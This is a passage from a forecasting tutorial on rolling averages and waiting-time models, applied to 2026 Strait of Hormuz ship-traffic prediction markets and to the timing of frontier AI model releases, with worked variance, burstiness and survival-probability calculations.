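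Busy days also tend to follow busy days. If the correlation between days j apart is ρ(j), the variance of the total of h days is

σ² × (h + 2 × [(h−1)ρ(1) + (h−2)ρ(2) + … + ρ(h−1)])

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each further day. For three days the bracketed part is 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the variance of the total is 5.5σ² instead of 3σ², and the standard deviation of the average is 2.0 instead of 1.5. Knowing today's value lowers that standard deviation to 1.9 and raises the forecast slightly, because today was a little busier than usual. Correlation can also be negative, for instance when ships held back by a storm one day sail the next. The total then varies less than the formula for independent days implies.

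### Which mean to use for the remaining days

In the example, μ was simply the latest 7-day average. This is a forecasting method in its own right, which statisticians call the simple moving average, and it implies a particular view of how the series behaves. Svetunkov and Petropoulos (2017), in *Old dog, new tricks*, worked out what that view is. They wrote each new value as the average of the last k values plus a random error:

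x(t) = (x(t−1) + x(t−2) + … + x(t−k)) / k + error

When k = 1, this is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value. As k grows large, it approaches a series that varies around a fixed level. For values in between, each surprise shifts the level a little, and the series never returns to a fixed mean.

That has two effects on the forecast. The expected values for the coming days are no longer all 54. They are 54.0, 54.3 and 55.3, because each forecast enters the window for the next one, and the average three days ahead rises from 55.1 to 55.4. The uncertainty also grows faster. A surprise tomorrow raises the forecast for the following day by one seventh of its size, and that raises later days in turn. Over h days, up to 7, the variance of the total is

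σ² × [1 + (8/7)² + (8/7)⁴ + … + (8/7)^(2(h−1))]

The variance of the total is 4.0σ² instead of 3σ² for three days, and 17.9σ² instead of 7σ² for seven. The standard deviation of the seven-day average is therefore 3.6 thousand requests, not 2.3 thousand. The fixed-level formula, which gives the smaller figures, suits a series that has stayed flat for months, while the other is better for a series whose level drifts. Svetunkov and Petropoulos also print a formula for the variance of a total, but the versions in their main text and appendix give different answers, so it is safer to add up the effects directly.

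Exponential smoothing, described above for lumpy counts, is the usual alternative. It gives older days steadily less weight, whereas a moving average weights its k days equally and ignores earlier days. Zhu's rule of thumb is that a smoothing constant α covers about 1/α days, so seven days would correspond to α = 0.14. A formula that Svetunkov and Petropoulos quote from earlier work gives 0.22 for seven days, but they found that the formula only roughly matched the constants that best fitted their data.

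One study compared forecasting methods, including a moving average and exponential smoothing, on 664 series of monthly sales from a pharmaceutical company. It chose the length of the moving average separately for each series. For total sales over the next three months, the moving average had an average error equal to 51% of one month's sales, against 53% for exponential smoothing. Its 80% ranges contained the outcome 82% of the time, against 78% for exponential smoothing. When the study ranked the methods by accuracy on individual months, the difference could have been due to chance. The study also excluded series with a changing trend, which favours methods that forecast a constant level.

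The best estimation window was often 12 to 16 months long. A forecaster answering a question about a 7-day average therefore has no reason to estimate μ from seven days of data. The question fixes the window for the outcome, but the forecaster can use four weeks of data, or exponential smoothing, to forecast the remaining days.

### Ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, carried about a fifth of the world's crude oil supply until war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Traffic then collapsed, and traders bet on when it would recover. Most of the contracts relied on PortWatch, a public data service that the International Monetary Fund runs with the University of Oxford.

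PortWatch counts ships from Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals, which broadcast each vessel's identity and position. Under the rules in IMF PortWatch's *Daily_Chokepoints_Data* (2026), the count covers container ships, tankers, dry bulk carriers, general cargo ships and vehicle carriers. PortWatch assigns each crossing to a date in Coordinated Universal Time and does not count the same ship again within 48 hours.

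World Monitor's *Strait of Hormuz Transit Report* (2026) summarizes the series as it stood on 27 July. Hamamoto (2026), in *512 Days of Hormuz Transit Data*, used a copy from 27 August that another website had redistributed. The average number of ships a day was:

| 2026 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Monitor | 89.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 18.2 (to 19 July) | |
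| Hamamoto | 78.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 4.9 (to 23 August) |

The two copies differ for every month from February to June, although both give 89.4 for October 2025. The IMF may have revised its counts, or the redistributing website may have left out some ships. Both copies show a partial recovery in June, which had disappeared by August in Hamamoto's copy.

### Late and revised data

The formulas above assume that yesterday's value is available today, but PortWatch updates weekly, on Tuesdays, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Chokepoint Pressure Index* (2026). Each update covers days through Sunday, so the latest value is about two days old just after an update and eight or nine days old just before the next one. In the formula σ√h / 7, h is therefore the number of days in the window that PortWatch has not yet published, including any that have already passed.

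Polymarket's *Avg. # of ships transiting Strait of Hormuz end of June?* asked for the 7-day average on Tuesday 30 June, which covers 24 to 30 June. If PortWatch kept to its schedule, the forecaster's information developed like this:

| Date | Latest day published | Days known, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 29 June | 21 June | 0 |
| Tuesday 30 June, after the update | 28 June | 5 |
| Tuesday 7 July, after the update | 5 July | 7 |

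An update like this probably explains a large price move in the spring. The prediction exchange Kalshi had a contract on whether the 7-day average for 1 April would be above 5. Octagon AI (2026), a site that analyses such contracts, recorded the price falling from 74% to 19% on 31 March and found no news to explain it. But 31 March was a Tuesday, when the new data would have filled in four of the seven days. The contract stayed open until the next update, on 7 April, which puzzled some traders because it had not settled on 1 April.

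Other sources can fill the gap, but they count different things. For 24 June, S&P Global reported 78 ships and PortWatch 51, a ratio of 1.5. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026) counted at least 346 crossings in August by ships without Iranian links, or 11 a day. That is more than twice Hamamoto's figure of 4.9 a day for all ships in most of the same month. A forecaster can scale down another source's count to estimate a missing PortWatch day, but the ratio varies too much to treat the estimate as a known value.

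Revisions are another problem. Energy Connects' *Dark Hormuz Transits Mount in Sign of Bigger Flows* reports that trackers often revised their counts when ships that had switched off their AIS signals reappeared. Iran-linked ships often kept their signals off until they reached the Strait of Malacca, about 13 days' sailing from Iran's main oil terminal. The International Energy Agency's *Middle East Maritime Chokepoints Shipping Monitor* warns that PortWatch's figures probably understate the traffic.

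Under Polymarket's rules for the 30 June question, however, a day's figure became final once PortWatch published the next day's figure. The forecaster therefore had to predict PortWatch's early figure, even if it was an inaccurate count of ships.

### When the level jumps

On 22 February, 127 ships passed through the strait, according to Hamamoto. There were 57 on 28 February, 20 on 1 March, 4 on 2 March and none on 4 March. A rolling average turns such a collapse into a slope. If the daily count drops from a to b and stays there, the average after m days is (a × (7 − m) + b × m) / 7. For a fall from 90 to 4:

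| Days at the new level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day average | 90 | 78 | 65 | 53 | 41 | 29 | 16 | 4 |

A forecaster who believes the new level will last can predict each day's change in the average. *Strait of Hormuz De Facto Closure* (2026), on the economics blog Econbrowser, noted that on 6 March Polymarket gave a 97% chance of "closure" by 31 March. The contract defined closure as an 80% fall in the 7-day average, which meant an average below 18 ships a day, down from 90 in February. Hamamoto's figures give an average of about 13 for 6 March, assuming 4 ships on each day he does not list. The average had probably already fallen below the threshold, and traders were waiting for the data.

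Upward jumps are harder to predict. PortWatch's count averaged 3 ships a day before the 8 April ceasefire and 12 a day in the week from 12 April, according to EconoFact's *Has the number of trading ships officially crossing the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). If daily counts of around 3 followed a Poisson distribution, the 7-day average would have a standard deviation of 0.65, and an average of 12 would be practically impossible.

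The forecaster has to add the chance of a jump separately. Suppose the seven-day average is 3 ships a day, the question is about the average three days from now, and there is a 10% chance that the strait reopens tomorrow and 40 ships a day pass. If it does, the average in three days will be (4 × 3 + 3 × 40) / 7, or about 19. The forecast should put 90% of the probability near 3 and 10% near 19. A single bell curve around the mean of the two scenarios, 4.6, would give most of its probability to values that neither scenario produces.

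### Different questions about one series

The arithmetic above is enough to answer a question about the average on a stated day. It also works for a weekly total, which is seven times the 7-day average. One contract in Kalshi's *Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026) was on whether the total for 22 to 28 June would be above 150, which means a 7-day average above 21.4. It traded at 27% at one point.

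The published monthly averages allow a rough check. Subtracting an estimate for the first two weeks of June leaves about 24 ships a day for the rest of the month in World Monitor's copy of the series, or 170 a week. Hamamoto's copy gives about 21 a day, or 150 a week, which is on the threshold, so the answer could have depended on which copy was used.

A rolling average is more likely to reach a level at some point before a deadline than on one particular day, because it has many chances to do so. In the example of the requests, the 7-day average has a standard deviation of 2.3 around 54, so its chance of being above 58 on a given day four weeks from now is 4%. The next 28 days contain four non-overlapping 7-day windows, and the chance that the average is above 58 in at least one of them is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. Including the overlapping windows raises that chance further.

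Polymarket's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by July 15* paid if PortWatch published a 7-day average of 60 or more ships a day for any date up to the deadline. Under the rules of a similar Polymarket contract, *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by end of June?*, a later revision could not disqualify a value that PortWatch had already published, so one mistaken figure could have settled the contract. FutureSearch's *When will traffic at the Strait of Hormuz return to normal?* (2026), a forecast for a similar Kalshi contract, started from the total number of ships required. An average above 60 needs more than 420 ships in seven days, and the average for 14 June was 2.57. To meet a 30 June deadline, traffic would have had to average more than 60 ships a day from 24 June, or about 84 a day from 26 June.

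FutureSearch judged this highly improbable, and it did not happen. According to World Monitor, the busiest day between 1 March and 19 July had 51 ships, so no rolling average within that period could exceed 51. Prices for later deadlines on the same average, such as 46% for 31 December in Orrery's *Strait of Hormuz traffic returns to normal by December 31?*, depend mostly on when traffic might jump, so forecasting them calls for a model of waiting times.

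Questions about the highest or lowest single day behave differently because the daily values aren't smoothed. In Kalshi's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a market on the highest daily count in June, the price was 42% for at least 40 ships and 34% for at least 60. World Monitor's peak of 51 would meet only the first threshold, but S&P Global's count of 78 for the same day would meet both.

Metaculus' *What will be the lowest number of oil tankers*, posted on a forecasting site that uses no money, asked about the lowest daily count between 15 June and 1 September 2025. The community forecast 25.9 and the answer was 27. World Monitor gives an average of 55.5 tankers a day for June 2025. If the daily counts varied independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 12 (an assumption that fits the result), the probability that the lowest of n days is at most m is

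1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability that one day is at most m. For 79 days the median of the lowest value is 27. The 7-day average of the same series would have a standard deviation of 4.5, and an average of 27 would be more than six standard deviations below the mean.

Under the same assumptions, the probability of two consecutive days below 15 tankers at some point in a year is about 0.005%. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will tanker ship daily transit calls* (2026) at one point gave the same event a 56% probability. Nearly all of that 56% must have come from the chance that the strait would close. It did close, and in March the whole strait averaged fewer than five ships a day.

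### A trailing count of model releases

A trailing 90-day count of AI model releases is a rolling total with a longer window. For a forecast 30 days ahead, 60 of the 90 days are already known. Suppose a laboratory has released nine models in the past 90 days, 4, 11, 11, 26, 38, 52, 63, 71 and 85 days ago. The window on any day covers that day and the 89 before it, so the release from 85 days ago leaves in 5 days, and those from 71 and 63 days ago leave in 19 and 27 days.

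In 30 days, six of the nine releases will still be in the window. If the laboratory continues at three releases every 30 days, the forecast is 6 + 3 = 9. All the uncertainty is in the new releases. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the 80% range is 7 to 11. If they follow a negative binomial distribution whose variance is 2.5 times its mean, as in the invented series of weekly releases above, the range is 6 to 13. In either case, the count cannot fall below six unless the tracker corrects its records.

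Unlike a ship average, the count changes only in whole steps, and the forecaster already knows the date of every downward step for the next 90 days. Barring new releases on those days, a 90-day count of the models on Google DeepMind's list will fall by three on 24 November and by four on 23 December, when the entries of 26 August and 24 September leave the window. A commentator might misread the December drop as a slowdown at Google, when it would only reflect the four entries of 24 September.

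Parts of the method work less well for model releases. The formula σ√h / 7 suits days that each contribute something to the total, but most days have no releases, so the forecaster needs a distribution for counts instead of a bell curve. A change in the release rate is also harder to detect than a change in ship traffic, which gives new evidence every day. A laboratory that normally releases three models a month has no releases in about half of all weeks, so one empty week is little evidence that it has stopped, and its 90-day count could stay high for weeks after its last release.

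The counts for known days may also change. Release trackers add models late, and the date on Google's list changes when Google updates a model card. An old release can then move to a later date in the window, so its expected drop-out date is wrong. If a question counts only models at general availability, a preview already in the tracker may have to come out of K.

Like Croston's method, a 90-day count does not reflect the time since the last release. A release counts the same whether it came 4 or 85 days ago, although the time elapsed may be the most useful fact in a single laboratory's record.

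## How frontier model releases are spaced in time

The time since the last release helps predict the next one only if releases come at fairly even intervals or in clusters, rather than at random. To find out which, a forecaster needs a list of past releases, but published lists disagree even on how many there have been.

### Counting the releases of 2025

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 24 releases in 2025. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026), a report compiled by software from a public release tracker, gives 84 for that year.

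The gap comes mostly from the inclusion rules. Segreto counts only flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories. It treats a family launched on one day as a single release, so the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026 count once. Keenable counts all public frontier language models from ten laboratories. Mistral, which Segreto leaves out, accounts for 32 of Keenable's 223 entries since 2018.

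Other tallies count releases differently. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) covers five laboratories and leaves out point releases (small upgrades to an existing version), although its list includes GPT-5.5. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and finds about 20 releases a month from major laboratories.

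| Tally | Laboratories | What counts | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | 5 | Flagships and major versions | 17 in the year to June 2026 |
| Segreto | 7 | Flagships, with same-day families counted once | 24 in 2025 |
| Keenable | 10 | All public frontier language models | 84 in 2025 |
| Tunguz | "Major" ones | Entries in a testing firm's catalogue | About 20 a month since November 2025 |

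A forecaster who applies one list's base rate to a question that uses another list's rule for which models count could be wrong by a factor of ten. The lists may also have gaps. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both wrote in mid-2026 that Meta had not shipped a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026. They may not have considered it good enough to count, but neither gives a rule that would exclude it.

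### Whether releases are speeding up

Every tally that goes back to 2023 shows a large increase in releases through 2025. Segreto counts 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025, and Keenable counts 21, 55 and 84 for the same years. The tallies differ on the trend since then.

Segreto reports 23 releases between 1 January and 16 July 2026, with the average gap falling from 14 days to 8. Keenable counts 55 releases by 31 July, compared with about 49 expected at the 2025 rate. That difference could easily be chance, since a Poisson count with a mean of 49 has a standard deviation of 7. Tunguz found a flat trend from November 2025 to August 2026.

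Epoch AI's list of the models it has scored shows how much the starting point matters:

| Quarter | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 21 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 24 |

The count more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when it was only three models higher than a year earlier. The list also depends on which models Epoch chose to test, so it is a poor guide to small changes in the industry's pace.

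The industry can release models more often without any company speeding up, if more companies are releasing them. If four companies each release a model every 32 days, a new one appears every 8 days on average, and with eight such companies, one appears every 4 days. Segreto attributes much of the industry's acceleration to this effect. Segreto also found that OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29, while Google's widened in 2026. SwiftAlerts also found OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up, while Google held level until a burst in spring 2026 and DeepSeek kept a steady pace.

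If the industry trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by about 2029, but Segreto doubts it will. Part of the recent increase came from laboratories replacing one big annual launch with smaller, more frequent updates, a change they can make only once. For a question about one company, the recent gaps between its releases are a better starting point than the industry's growth rate.

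### Two measures of clustering

The variance-to-mean ratio measures clustering in counts:

D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

The forecaster divides the release history into equal periods, such as quarters, counts the releases in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio near 1. Clustered releases give a higher ratio (the overdispersion described earlier), and evenly spaced releases give a lower one.

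The burstiness parameter, which Goh and Barabási proposed in 2008, uses the gaps between events and so needs no choice of period:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If every gap is the same length, σ is 0 and B is −1. In a Poisson process, σ equals μ, so B is 0. When many short gaps are mixed with a few very long ones, σ is much larger than μ and B approaches 1.

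With few events, B cannot cover that full scale. The most uneven arrangement of 17 gaps, in which 16 are zero, gives σ/μ = 4 and so B = 0.6. Random events also give a slightly negative B. Kim and Jo published a correction in 2016 that restores the three reference points:

B = (√(n+1) × r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) × r + √(n−1))

where r is σ/μ and n is the number of gaps. For short series, this version gives −1 for equal gaps, 0 for the σ/μ typical of random events, and 1 for the most uneven arrangement possible.

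### The spacing of record-setting releases

A record-setting release is a model that scores higher on a chosen index than every earlier model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI lists records separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Merging the two lists removes five non-reasoning models that led their own group but scored below an earlier reasoning model. Four scored below OpenAI's o1-mini, and the fifth, GPT-4.5, scored below OpenAI's o1.

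Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 ends the merged list with Claude Fable 5. Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra higher, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives its release date as 3 September. The full list since GPT-4 lost the lead is:

| Model | Date | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 38 |
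| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 47 |
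| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 86 |

The list up to Claude Fable 5 matches The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports 17 lead changes and a median of about seven weeks at the top.

The 17 gaps add up to 917 days, so μ is 53.9. Their standard deviation σ is 24.7, which gives

B = (24.7 − 53.9) / (24.7 + 53.9) = −0.37

The corrected version gives −0.41, so records have come more regularly than a Poisson process would produce. For 17 gaps from a Poisson process, σ/μ averages about 0.92 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The observed 0.46 is a little more than two standard deviations lower, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rarity of short gaps is the clearest sign of regularity. A Poisson process with the same mean would give four or five gaps of 16 days or less, and the list has one.

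Counts by quarter also suggest that records are spaced more evenly than a Poisson process would produce. From the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the numbers of records were 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. Their variance is 0.69 and their mean is 1.78, so their ratio, D, is 0.39. This evidence is weaker, because nine quarters of a Poisson process would give a ratio that low about 7% of the time.

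Several choices went into these figures, and two of them matter a great deal:

| Choice | Mean gap | σ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 53.9 | 24.7 | −0.37 |
| Date Gemini 2.5 Pro to Google's announcement, 25 March 2025 | 53.9 | 23.5 | −0.39 |
| Count Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) as a record | 50.9 | 26.7 | −0.31 |
| Count both models when two released on one day beat the old record | 41.7 | 31.4 | −0.14 |
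| Start from GPT-4 in March 2023 | 70.5 | 72.4 | +0.01 |

The fourth row covers five dates, such as 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together. Counting both models adds a gap of zero each time. These zeros result from how companies package models and don't help predict when the next record will come. The last row is harder to dismiss because it includes the 352 days that GPT-4 led the index, and that single gap makes the series look random. A forecaster may reasonably leave that gap out, since GPT-4 had far fewer competitors than a leading model has now. But the series is regular only because it begins after the longest gap, so a forecast should allow some probability of another very long one.

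B also doesn't account for the order of the gaps. Three of the four longest gaps came in a row, between June 2024 and March 2025, which suggests that the pace drifts over time. Since then the average gap has been steady, at 46 days for the five gaps from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and 48 days for the six after that, so this list shows no acceleration since late 2025.

Spacing has been regular on Epoch's index but has varied much more on the index that Keenable's report uses to track leaders. The average of the last five gaps on that index fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

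The most likely reason for the regularity is that a record requires a real improvement. A lab can release a minor update a week after a major model, but the update will rarely beat the world's best score. OpenAI also set 13 of the 18 records, so the list partly reflects one company's release schedule.

### Twelve models in six weeks

Releases in general, most of which set no record, looked much less regular in autumn 2026. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 12 major proprietary models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, which brought the four companies' total for the year to 44.

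TecAdmin (2026) gives dates for many of them. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, then released Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and Amar Ujala also lists GPT-6.1 Terra. That leaves five from Anthropic and Meta. Two are probably Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Meta introduced Muse Ember the same day, and FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full among releases from the week of 12 October.

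This tally also has gaps and inconsistencies in what it counts. It includes GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.4 nano, which Epoch AI dates to the same day. It counts only three OpenAI models in the six weeks, leaving out GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI limited to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Yet it seems to include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also restricts to verified organisations. It omits the Chinese companies Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu, which also released models in November, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

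The tally implies 32 models in the 279 days before 7 October. At that rate, the next 43 days would have had about 4.9 models (32 × 43 / 279). The Poisson probability of 12 or more when the mean is 4.9 is about 0.5%. This would be strong evidence that something had changed, but it is weaker for three reasons.

Companies often release several models at once. If the list above is right, the 12 models came in nine launches, six with one model and three with two. If the number of launches follows a Poisson distribution and s is the number of models in a launch, the variance-to-mean ratio of the total number of models is the mean of s² divided by the mean of s. Here the ratio is (6 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 12 = 1.5. A negative binomial distribution with that ratio gives a 2% chance of 12 or more models.

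The choice of window matters more. The 0.5% would be correct for a window that someone fixed in advance. Newspapers write about six busy weeks because they are busy, so the relevant probability is that some 43-day window in the year would contain 12 releases. Statisticians call the largest number of events in any window of a given length the scan statistic. For a Poisson process, the probability that it reaches k is approximately

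1 − F(k−1) × exp[−(1 − m/k) × M × p(k−1)]

where m is the expected number of events in one window and M is the expected number in the rest of the period. F(k−1) is the Poisson probability of at most k−1 events in a window, and p(k−1) is the probability of exactly k−1.

With the rate from before October, m is 4.9, M is 32 and the probability is 14%. That rate is biased downward because it leaves out the busiest weeks. With the average rate for the whole period up to 18 November, m is 5.9, M is 38 and the probability is 34%. A random process would therefore produce a burst like this about once every three to seven years, even without allowing for same-day launches.

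The busy period had already begun by September. Amar Ujala lists four OpenAI models for that month, and IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing CNBC, describes four more from the other companies. At least eight models in 30 days is equivalent to at least 11.5 in 43 days, so the 12 models in the following 43-day window were in line with September's pace.

On 18 November, a forecaster estimating the number of models released in the next 30 days could have used the average for the year to date (4.1 models) or the average since 1 September (at least 7.6). Neither is fully reliable, because the recent average comes from 11 weeks that stand out in hindsight, and the yearly average does not reflect a rise that had lasted more than two months. Weighting them equally gives about 6 models, and the range around that estimate should come from a count model whose variance is larger than its mean.

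### Whether launches trigger launches

One explanation for bursts is that companies respond to each other's releases. Segreto argues that any laboratory that slows down soon loses customers. TecAdmin describes OpenAI as having "answered" its rivals with GPT-6.2. If this explanation is right, one launch is a leading indicator of others.

A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, expresses this idea mathematically. The expected number of launches per day at time t is

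λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α × e^(−β × (t − tᵢ))

where λ₀ is the baseline rate and the sum runs over all past launches, at times tᵢ. Each launch raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. The ratio α/β, called the branching ratio, is the average number of further launches that each launch directly triggers. If it is below 1, the process settles at a long-run rate of λ₀ / (1 − α/β), and the variance-to-mean ratio over long periods approaches 1 / (1 − α/β)².

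For example, suppose λ₀ is 0.08 launches a day, α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The branching ratio is then 0.25, so every four launches directly trigger one more on average. A launch raises the rate from 0.08 to 0.13 a day, and half the increase is gone after 3.5 days. The process averages one launch every 9.4 days, and the variance-to-mean ratio approaches 1.8. The chance of at least one launch is 1 − e^(−0.56), or 43%, in a quiet week and 53% in the week after a launch. Triggering of that strength would change a one-week forecast by ten percentage points, which is useful but modest.

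Epoch AI's list has 22 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 5 February and 13 August 2026, counting several models from one company on the same day as one launch. The mean gap between launches is 9.0 days and the standard deviation is 5.3, so B is −0.26. If launches triggered others within days, there would be many short gaps and B would be positive.

Counting pairs of launches from rival companies tests the claim more directly. The 22 launches form 177 such pairs. If the dates were random, about 6.5 pairs would fall within three days of each other, and the list has 5. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day, 5 February, as did OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. Random dates would produce about one same-day pair on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time.

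Four companies launched models in the first three days of September: Anthropic on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra, on Thursday. At the rate of the previous eight months, the chance of four launches in any particular three-day period is about 0.02%, and the chance of this happening at some point in the year up to then is about 4%. This is mild evidence that releases cluster, though people noticed these launches because the timing was striking.

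IT之家 gives two explanations for that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed part of the faster pace to everyone being back from the summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, described developers trying to keep up with rivals while competing for customers' budgets. Altman's explanation is a common cause, which makes launches cluster even if companies ignore one another. Shared hardware cycles are another, because laboratories that receive a new generation of chips at about the same time may have their next models ready in the same few months.

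Counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a Hawkes process and a process whose baseline rises and falls for outside reasons can both produce busy and quiet periods with the same variance-to-mean ratio. Fitting a Hawkes model with a constant baseline to a series with a rising rate will attribute part of the rise to triggering.

The timing of releases within a cluster is more informative. Training and testing a new model takes months, so a company can respond to a rival's launch that week only by moving the date of a model that is nearly ready. Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available on 10 November, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but TecAdmin reports that Google gave cyber defenders a preview in late October, so its release was clearly already in preparation. A launch on the same day as a rival's can be a response only if the company knew the date in advance.

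If rivalry mostly changes when companies launch, a cluster should be followed by a lull, and the total for the quarter should barely change. The standard Hawkes process instead assumes that launches trigger additional ones, which would raise the total. No lull followed the September launches; the four companies kept up a similar pace through mid-November. A higher underlying rate explains that better than a chain of reactions. Chip deliveries could have raised the rate over several months, but they can't explain four launches in three days. The end of the holidays, or companies shifting their dates by a few days, could explain that cluster.

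About 20 launches are too few to estimate a baseline, a jump and a decay separately. For a question about next week, a forecaster could raise the probability by a few percentage points after a rival's launch. For a question about the next quarter, the rival's launch hardly matters, and estimating the current rate is more useful.

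## Turning the spacing into a probability by a date

Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index have come at fairly even intervals, so the number of days since the last record helps predict when the next one will come. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, can turn a list of past gaps into a probability that the next record comes by a given date.

### Hazard and survival

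Let T be the wait from one event to the next. The survival function is the probability that the wait lasts longer than t days:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the probability that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, write it for whole periods, such as days:

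h(k) = P(T = k) / P(T ≥ k)

A wait lasts longer than k days only if the event fails to happen on each of them, so

S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

With a hazard of 2% per day, the chance of an event within 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Adding the thirty daily chances gives 60%, which is too high because each day's 2% applies only if the event has not already happened.

Forecasters usually meet a question partway through a wait. If w days have already passed, the probability of an event in the next d days is

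1 − S(w + d) / S(w)

### Exponential, gamma and Weibull models

In a Poisson process the hazard never changes, and the waits follow an exponential distribution with mean μ:

S(t) = e^(−t/μ)

Putting this into the formula for a wait already under way gives 1 − e^(−d/μ). The w cancels, so the time already waited doesn't affect the probability.

The gamma distribution has a shape k and a scale θ. Its mean is kθ and its variance is kθ², so a forecaster can get both parameters from the mean and standard deviation of past gaps:

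k = (μ/σ)²  and  θ = σ²/μ

When k is a whole number greater than 1, a gamma wait is the sum of k exponential stages, each averaging θ days. An event is unlikely just after the previous one, because all the stages still lie ahead, and becomes more likely as the wait grows, with the hazard rising from zero toward 1/θ. With k = 1 the gamma is the exponential, and with k below 1 the hazard falls over time.

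The Weibull distribution also allows a rising or falling hazard:

S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^c)

If the shape c is above 1, the hazard rises without limit. A good approximation for c is (σ/μ)^(−1.086), and the scale η is μ / Γ(1 + 1/c).

On 8 August 2026, 60 days had passed since Claude Fable 5 set the record. The 16 earlier gaps averaged 52 days with a standard deviation of 24. These give k = 4.69 and θ = 11.08 for the gamma, and c = 2.3 and η = 58.7 for the Weibull. In a spreadsheet, 1 − GAMMA.DIST(60, 4.69, 11.08, TRUE) gives S(60) = 0.319, and the same formula with 90 gives S(90) = 0.073. The gamma probability of a new record in the next 30 days is therefore 1 − 0.073 / 0.319, or 77%. The exponential model gives 44%.

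The table shows the chance of a record in the next 30 days for different waits. The last row shows how often a record came within 30 days among the 16 gaps.

| Days since the last record | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Gamma | 18% | 61% | 77% | 83% |
| Weibull | 19% | 57% | 80% | 92% |
| Past gaps | 3 of 16 | 9 of 13 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

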